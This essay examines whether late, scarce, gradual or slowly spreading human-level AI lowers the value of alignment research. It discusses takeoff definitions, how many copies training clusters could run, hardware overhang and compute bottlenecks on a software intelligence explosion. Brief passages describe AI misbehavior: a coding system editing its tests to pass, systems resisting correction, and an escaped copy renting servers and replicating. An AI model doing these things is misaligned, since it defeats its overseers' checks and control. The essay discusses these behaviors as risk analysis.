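# How the Speed and Spread of Human-Level AI Affect the Importance of Alignment

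## Four meanings of "slow" and the argument that slowness lowers the stakes

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check what it has done. It can fail in a small way if, for example, a developer rewards a programming system each time its code passes a set of tests, and the system learns to edit the tests. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that somebody soon finds. The larger worry is that systems more capable than their supervisors might learn equally unintended behavior and be able to stop people from correcting it.

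Many people think the urgency of alignment depends on how fast powerful AI comes. If it comes slowly, they reason, people will have time to see what goes wrong and fix it, so alignment needs less effort today. This argument is plausible but hard to assess, because "slow" can mean at least four things: powerful AI might arrive late, be scarce because each copy needs hardware that is in short supply, improve only gradually once it exists, or spread slowly through the economy.

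### The vocabulary

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as a competent person. "Nearly all" matters because the abilities of current systems are so uneven. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous questions in mathematics, but it cannot do a video editor's job, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It is therefore not human-level AI in this sense.

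The industry's own term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and its meaning varies. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a higher bar than competence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind. They also expect a longer wait between AGI and superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything), partly because their milder version would arrive sooner.

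A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. People are often careless about stating the level, so two people who both say "2030" may be making different forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that a timeline might refer to, including the first system with some particular ability, the first real effect on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out.

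Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Its speed is a separate question from its date, because a capability can arrive late and then improve quickly, as happened with the board game Go. Programmers worked on Go for decades with poor results. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AI then went, within about a year, from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

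Diffusion is the spread of a technology into products, firms and institutions after its invention. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates how it differs from invention and innovation. Creating the next large language model is invention, turning the model into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The first two steps don't guarantee that diffusion will be quick.

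### Late, scarce, gradual, slow to spread

Each kind of slowness can occur without the other three. Some invented cases make this easier to see.

Suppose nobody manages to create human-level AI until 2060. By then chips are so plentiful that a billion copies can run on the first day, the system improves itself far past human ability in a month, and firms that have waited thirty years for it adopt it quickly. This AI is slow only in the sense that it arrives late. Some people still have late timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together two forecasters in November 2026. Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil had a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2027. We can't infer from either date alone what the following year would look like.

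Now suppose the only constraint is a shortage of chips. Human-level AI arrives in 2027, but one copy fills a large part of a data centre, so the whole world can run only a few thousand. Customers buy every available hour and willingly reorganise their work around it. The copies the developer keeps make rapid progress on their own successors, which are far more capable but need just as much hardware.

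Or the 2027 system might be cheap and in every office by the following spring, but then hardly improve, staying about as good as a competent professional for twenty years. That would be an enormous upheaval, but it would count as a gradual takeoff, or perhaps not as a takeoff at all.

The remaining case is slow diffusion. For example, a developer might reach human-level AI in 2027, have spare chips, and within a year be running a far better system internally. Hospitals, courts and factories could still work much as before in 2040 because of liability, regulation and habit. Cotra suspects that expecting this combination, or something close to it, explains much of today's scepticism about AI risk, because many people who are relaxed about the risk now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the world very late. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment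 Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Even people familiar with the debate confuse these claims. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon (2024) admits to having long understood "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time, when the people using the term mostly meant a smooth takeoff. A smooth takeoff may well come sooner. If progress is smooth, useful AI tools exist well before human level and developers use them to create the next tools, so the whole process starts earlier. If progress is sharp, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Raemon would like everyone to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but not everyone has adopted these terms.

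OpenAI's 2023 essay, shared on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, distinguishes when AGI arrives from how fast it takes off. It uses a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, because an early start seemed to make coordination easier and would leave a smaller stockpile of unused computing power to feed a sudden jump. On that view, a later arrival could make takeoff faster, and takeoff speed is what matters for safety.

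### How fast a slow takeoff can be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of this vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by duration. As summarized in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, the move from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Duration determines which responses are feasible, such as whether a parliament has time to act.

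Bostrom also gave a simple equation for the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. If the AI supplies most of the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Much of the dispute about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, is about how quickly recalcitrance rises.

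In a 2018 blog post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which measures the world economy instead of the AI. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* presents this definition alongside the earlier one.

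Output that doubles in four years at a steady rate grows about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), while output that doubles in one year grows 100%. World output currently grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. In the slow scenario, a world economy of $100 trillion would grow to $119 trillion, $141 trillion, $168 trillion and $200 trillion in successive years. The next doubling might then take only one year, because the definition requires the four-year doubling to come first but sets no minimum gap between the two.

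This differs from what most people picture when they hear "slow", and from Bostrom's usage. A takeoff that lasts three years is "moderate" for Bostrom and may be "slow" for Christiano. Bostrom also measures takeoff from human level, while a four-year doubling could begin earlier, driven mostly by weaker systems.

To test whether anything faster than Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unusual, AI Impacts searched historical estimates of gross world product for any doubling in *n* years that was not preceded by a doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years after never having doubled in as few as four thousand, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Economic figures for the Neolithic are mostly guesswork, so neither example is strong evidence. Every later acceleration in the data,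 including the industrial revolution, was "slow" in Christiano's sense.

Smooth progress in AI can also look abrupt in the economic statistics. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point, and a reply, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output counted as 1, the total is 2 when AI output equals human output. A year later it is 1 + 3 = 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the two were equal, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so with a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy just completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.

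The result depends on the growth rate. Suppose human output stays flat and AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because the total rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output over the next year. Total output grew by only about 12% in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential throughout.

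The reply then lists factors that would lengthen the process, chiefly that people and machines need each other's work and that capital takes time to accumulate. Even so, its author had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to 40–50%, with most of the increase in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

Tom Davidson, who modelled such a "slow" takeoff in 2023, also thinks the name is a mistake. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

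Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology because economic output brings its own complications. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make per calendar year. On the classic fast view, little changes in the physical world for some months while the software improves, and then centuries' worth of technology appears in months or less. On the slow view, AI also has to automate its own physical supply chain, including chips, before the feedback loop takes full effect, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics would answer that research might go modestly faster, or might merely avoid slowing down, and their disagreement with both views is much larger than the one between "slow" and "fast".

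Christiano's forecast has become much more urgent since 2018. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

### What makes alignment work valuable

To say that slowness makes alignment matter less is to make a claim about a product of three quantities. Call the value of a piece of alignment work *V*:

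*V* = *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that alignment decides the outcome, meaning that the world reaches a point where a misaligned system would do irreversible harm and nothing else (the law, competitors, an engineer who can cut the power) would stop it. *L* is the size of the loss if things go wrong at that point. *d* is how much this piece of work, done now, shifts the odds at that point.

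As a made-up example, if *p* is 20%, *L* is the lives of the eight billion people now alive, and *d* is one percentage point, the work saves 16 million lives in expectation. If *p* is 2% instead, it saves a tenth as many, 1.6 million, which is still a very large number because *L* is so large. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put *L* at its maximum because they expect human extinction if researchers create superintelligence with anything like present methods. Somebody who expects misaligned systems to cause a series of local accidents would use a far smaller *L* and could reach a different conclusion with the same *p*.

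Slowness might change any of these quantities. A warning period could lower *p*. A late arrival could lower *d* if today's research is obsolete by the time anyone needs it, or raise *d* if slow research programmes have time to produce results.

### The argument

The economist Robin Hanson makes the clearest case for waiting in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, August 2017). "Foom" is a nickname for a local intelligence explosion, in which a small team finds a big improvement to its AI, the improved AI helps find several more, and within hours to months that one system is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson considers this unlikely, and argues that without foom, society at large has little reason to work on AI risk now.

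Hanson compares AI to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet they mostly stay under control. Law, competition, social norms and politics constrain them without anyone inspecting their motives or approving their actions in advance, and an organisation's owners have their own reasons to keep control of it. He sees no reason AI should be different if no single system can get far ahead of everyone else. He grants that new problems may appear, but asks "why not mostly wait and deal with any such problems later?"

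Hanson finds it improbable that one small project will get far ahead of all the others. This view still allows that the world economy as a whole could grow very quickly and that machines could become much smarter than people, perhaps soon. Hanson recognizes one other motive for acting early, the wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one, but does not find that goal obviously worthwhile.

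Hanson's later statements add to the case for delay. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he argues from opportunity cost that people will know more later, so spending resources now needs a compelling reason. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the same interview, adds that he expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a rebuttal, quotes a more recent essay in which Hanson says that efforts at control work best with experience of systems actually in use. He gives the comparison that people in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

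Some people who take the danger more seriously agree with parts of this argument. OpenAI argued in a 2023 essay that a gradual transition gives the public and policymakers time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place, and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. But it also said it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and it did not conclude that alignment research could wait.

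Put together, and stated more generally than Hanson states it, the argument runs:

1. AI will be slow in at least one sense: late, scarce, gradual or slow to spread.
2. Slowness keeps a misaligned system from doing irreversible harm before people notice.
3. What people notice, they fix.
4. So alignment research now matters less.

The claims about noticing and fixing are claims that *p* is small. Hanson's comparison with the year 1500 is a claim that *d* is small, which could be true even if *p* were large. The argument includes no claim about *L*. It also works only if "slow" means the same thing throughout. Someone who believes that AI will be slow because hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt it has to show that slow adoption in particular would keep a misaligned system from doing irreversible harm. An argument from a late arrival date would need a separate defence.

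## How many human-level systems the available hardware could run

Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so when training ends, the developer can run many copies on the chips it used for months of training. This weakens one argument for waiting, which assumes that human-level AI will need so much hardware that only a few copies can run at first, and that a few copies can't do irreversible harm.

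### From a training cluster to a workforce

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of about three-quarters of a word. To generate one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations. Training on one token costs about three times as much. The computer first makes a prediction (2*N* operations) and then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change (about 4*N* more). For a model trained on *D* tokens:

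training cost ≈ 6*ND*

cost of generating one token ≈ 2*N*

tokens the same cluster can generate in the time training took ≈ 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

The number of copies a training cluster can run does not depend on the size of the model. A model ten times bigger needs a cluster ten times bigger to train it in the same time, and that cluster can run just as many copies of the bigger model.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same cluster can generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. If one worker produces 10 tokens a second, that equals the output of about 520,000 workers. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, if people think at about 380 words a minute, and the copies can run 24 hours a day. Adjusting for both, the cluster could do the work of about 1.9 million people working eight-hour days.

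Suppose that human-level work takes 100 times as many tokens, because the system has to try many approaches, check them and discard most of them. The same cluster then supports about 5,200 workers, the staff of one large company. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and the number of workers is inversely proportional to it.

The formula also leaves out memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run an open model with a trillion parameters. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, largely because the chips must fetch the stored context from memory. An AI agent on a long job is at the slower end of that range. Even that rate would support 50 million AI workers at 10 tokens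 a second each, or 500,000 if each needs 1,000.

Counting only the training cluster, on the other hand, gives too low an estimate, because developers own or rent far more computing power than that. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments and only a minority to final training runs.

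### Published estimates

The best-known estimate is from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the training hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI no smarter than people could still overpower them through numbers and resources.

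Karnofsky's training figure is about 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing Grok 4's training compute by the compute he assumes for running one copy for a year gives about 160,000 copies. If human-level AI arrives sooner than he assumed, on a smaller training run, his method gives a much smaller population.

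Other estimates start from the chips that a company already uses to serve customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens that a person might think in a working day gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work, so Epoch also looked at how many tokens it used on software tasks that take a person an hour. Scaled up to an eight-hour workday, that was 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These estimates cover only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

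*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same method to AI research and estimates that OpenAI alone could run between 2 million and 200 million automated researchers. That range assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

### Why the first systems may be costly to run

For years developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, much of the improvement has come from letting models work longer on each problem. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a system uses 100 times as much inference compute (the computation used to run a model) to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run 1% as many copies, or the same number at 1% of the speed.

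The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, a developer couldn't run millions of copies at a profit and spend the proceeds on more chips. Politicians would have time to see such a system demonstrated, and safety researchers would have time to study it, before it transformed anything.

A factor of 100 may be too low. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, mentions that OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model used. In the worked example above, a multiplier of 10,000 would leave 52 workers. This is about the strongest case for scarcity, and I see no arithmetic that rules it out.

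The cost penalty probably wouldn't last, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls rapidly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices across six benchmarks were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost penalty would disappear in 15 months; at the slowest rate in the range, it would take a little over two years. But prices for answering exam questions may be a poor guide to the price of a long, messy job, and the fastest declines were recent, so they may not continue.

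A more cautious calculation gives a similar answer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of running a language model about every six months, or fourfold a year. If the stock of chips also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, capacity rises tenfold a year, and the 5,200 workers become 520,000 in two years.

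Developers can also shift compute from running models back to training them, by letting a model think at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeating this step. With its full search through possible moves, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, it still had a rating of 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. Ord leaves open whether language models can improve as much by this method. To the extent that they can, the first human-level system might need a lot of compute to run, and its successor much less.

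### Hardware overhang

The number of copies that can run on the first day also depends on why human-level AI didn't arrive sooner. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a then-popular argument that cheap, brain-scale computers would soon lead to human-level AI. They asked what would follow depending on whether hardware was the obstacle.

Sandberg summarized their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system appears as soon as somebody can barely afford to run it. There are no spare machines for more copies, and further growth has to wait for more chips. If the obstacle is a missing idea, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it. By the time they find it, the world has far more computing power than one human-level system needs. This surplus, called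 a hardware overhang, allows a sudden jump to many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth transition is hard to argue for.

This makes it hard to combine two of the reasons for waiting, that human-level AI will arrive late and that copies will be scarce when it does. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 because researchers lack some fundamental insight should also expect copies to be plentiful by then. Both reasons can hold if the delay comes from the chips themselves, for example because a war or a treaty stops their production for decades.

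In 2010 the evidence seemed to favour the view that AI was held back by a missing idea. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without anything like a matching gain in machine intelligence. The years since 2020 look more like the hardware-limited case, with developers increasing their training computation about fivefold each year. This does not rule out an overhang, because Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited project has trouble running its AI, whereas today's developers are short of hardware for training. When training ends, the cluster is free to run copies of the AI, and the overhang is the 520,000 workers (or 5,200, or 52) of the example.

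The overhang extends beyond one developer's machines. At the end of 2025, the five developers in Epoch's chip-users data had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, the industry's standard unit of computing power, on Epoch's central estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at that time above 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists likely users of the remainder, including smaller language-model companies, image and video generators, and the recommender systems behind online feeds. The owner of the first human-level system could outbid many of them for computing power.

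In its 2023 essay, OpenAI gave worry about an overhang as one reason for favouring an early start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that one AI filling much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which a thousand faster and smarter AIs could run. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room for such gains. They add that if training is the bottleneck, completing it creates an overhang anyway, and that meeting more capable AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make AIs that care about what their designers want.

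The first of these replies depends on intelligence having thresholds, and their main evidence for that is an analogy with chimpanzees and humans. The point about training doesn't require thresholds, and it seems to me decisive against the simple version of the case for racing. Racing has also increased the amount of hardware available. Yudkowsky and Soares call OpenAI's argument hollow because its chief executive, Sam Altman, went on to build much more computing hardware. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

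Deliberate restraint also creates an overhang problem. If governments allow human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available hardware, a single copy that escaped could rent servers through human allies, earn money and make more copies of itself. Karnofsky describes this situation with Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Running only a few copies is therefore much safer when the world has few chips.

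### Chips, power, money and votes in 2026

In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in the semiconductor newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million and expected about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. But newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which matter a great deal for agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

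Demand is growing even faster. The number of tokens that AI providers process has been rising about tenfold a year, so there can be many copies and still not enough to meet demand.

Shortages of electricity or memory chips could slow the supply of hardware. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York, but so far builders have kept finding more power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. For memory chips, Chip Briefing quotes the historian Chris Miller on a severe shortage, and an analyst's report that prices rose 80 to 100% in one quarter.

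Funding is also getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on outside finance. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). However, Epoch examined Anthropic's expansion in August and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

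Local opposition may also limit the building of data centres. Protests over electricity prices, water and pollution made data centres an issue in the American midterm elections. On November 3, voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

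Opposition to data centres would have to be national and long-lasting to affect the number of copies as much as the uncertainty about how many tokens a human-level worker needs. That uncertainty covers a factor of 100 and perhaps 10,000. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months, a complete nine-month halt would leave half as many copies as there would otherwise have been, and a three-year halt would leave a sixteenth as many. A town that refuses a data centre may only move it to another town.

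### What a few thousand copies could do

Scarcity rules out some dangers for a while, because a few thousand copies can't outnumber humanity, run the economy or operate most of its machines. Karnofsky's route to catastrophe, in which AIs prevail through numbers alone, would require more hardware or better software.

Even so few workers would be hard for people to monitor closely. The cluster in the example still produces 5.2 million tokens a second when it runs only 5,200 of them, because each one thinks a hundred times as much. Reading all of it at 380 words a minute would take over 600,000 people working without a break, so supervisors would have to read samples or rely on other AIs to do the reading.

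Governments are in a better position. Big data centres are hard to hide. Epoch uses mostly satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71% of the world total. As long as human-level systems require this sort of hardware, a rule about who may run them, and for what, would need the cooperation of only a few firms and states.

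Ord notes, however, that although training works best on one huge site, a developer can spread the running of a model over many smaller ones, which are harder to track. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation also miss models that become more capable by using more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, could then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times the usual inference. And if software keeps getting more efficient, a dangerous system that needs regulated hardware one year will run on unregulated hardware in a later year.

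The larger problem for the scarcity argument is that the developer may keep the copies for itself. Scarce goods go to whoever values them most, and an AI developer may well value its own system more than any customer does. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies together have on the order of 10,000 employees, not all of whom are researchers. So 5,200 human-level workers would be a trivial addition to a world workforce of billions, but they would increase the staff of the frontier industry by about half, and a single company would own them all.

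There are signs of this already. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected computing power to shift towards automating research, and predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies, each at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its hardware. Developers also have a reason to serve customers, whose payments cover the rent on the chips, but they can sell most of the copies and keep the rest for research.

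If the copies a company keeps for itself design a next version that needs less hardware to run, they also relieve the shortage. Their progress might be limited because AI experiments need the same scarce chips, though how much that would slow them is a separate dispute. Still, the possibility changes how scarcity affects *p*, the chance that alignment decides the outcome. A hardware shortage makes a misaligned system less likely to do great damage outside the company in its first year, but it does much less to reduce the risk from a few thousand misaligned copies inside the company that are designing their successors.

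The shortage might still give researchers time for the study Ord has in mind, examining a real human-level system before it is cheap enough for widespread use. That would make alignment work more valuable in those months, if the researchers could get access. They would have to compete for copies with paying customers and the developer's own research teams.

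## Whether limited computing power stops AI from speeding up its own development

The copies that a developer keeps for AI research could start a software intelligence explosion. When they find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, and those copies look for the next improvement.

Two main things slow this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and testing an idea often means training a model, which takes chips. The argument from scarcity could still hold if the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, because a shortage of hardware would then slow progress inside the company too.

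### When the loop speeds up

The economist Charles Jones devised the usual model of the first brake in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Here, *A* stands for software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful AI work a given stock of chips can do, and *R* for the research labour applied each year. "Software" includes training data and training methods as well as algorithms.

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ / *A*^β

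The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as software improves. Once AI does all the research, *R* is proportional to the number of chips times *A*. With the chips held fixed, this gives:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called *r*, the returns to research effort. People can try to estimate *r* from history, because it equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

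Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes 100 days, and ignore duplicated work. If *r* is 1, the second doubling needs twice as much research as the first, but there are twice as many researchers, so it also takes 100 days. If *r* is 2, the second doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and takes 71 days, the third takes 50 and the fourth 35. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling needs four times as much research and takes 200 days, and the third takes 400. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 341 days, so something the formula leaves out must slow them before then.

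*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the same threshold but uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β. This *r* must also exceed 1 for acceleration, but its values are not interchangeable with the ones here. The paper also notes that the formula describes an explosion of labour, in which copies get cheaper but not smarter. A developer could use its software gains to make smarter systems whenever that worked better, so the paper treats the model as something of a lower bound.

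Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide ranges extending below 1. They don't put much trust in these figures. For example, language models borrowed an important technique from computer vision, and a count of papers on language misses the work that went into that technique.

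Ho and Whitfill also noticed that the data come from years when laboratories were gaining computing power as well as researchers, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, and Ho and Whitfill guess that compute took about two-thirds of the research budget. If labour accounts for a third of research input, *r* falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

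### The ceiling on the pace

That correction assumes an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps somewhat even if the compute never grows. It might not. Past some point, another million researchers might have nothing to do until more chips arrive. A formula that economists use for factories covers both possibilities:

*F* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is cognitive labour, human or artificial (not the loss *L* of the first section). The weight α sets the relative importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The intermediate case is ρ = 0, or σ = 1.

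If *K* and *L* are both set to 1 today, *F* is also 1. If ρ is negative and *K* stays fixed while *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ approaches zero and *F* approaches α^(1/ρ). Research then can't go faster than α^(1/ρ) times today's pace, however many researchers the developer adds and however clever they are.

With α at 0.5, the formula gives the following speeds, as multiples of today's:

| ρ | σ | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
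|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Sceptics of a software explosion point to estimates from the rest of the economy, where ρ tends to lie between about −1.2 and −0.15. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. After reaching that ceiling, progress would slow down again, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effective research effort stayed constant.

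### Whether AI research resembles a factory

Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Part of his reply is that the factory estimates are weak evidence. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company became as good as its best.

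Davidson also argues that bottlenecks weaken with time, because people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps for this reason. A factory might need decades to adapt, while fast-thinking AIs might redesign their research process in days or weeks.

A more direct argument against a ceiling of two or six is that a laboratory with unlimited talent could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failing ones early and make all its code efficient. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, and so concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could disagree with it. As the table shows, the exact value of ρ within that range matters much less when labour increases a thousandfold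 than when it increases a millionfold, so if Davidson is right, compute would constrain the late stages of an explosion far more than the early ones.

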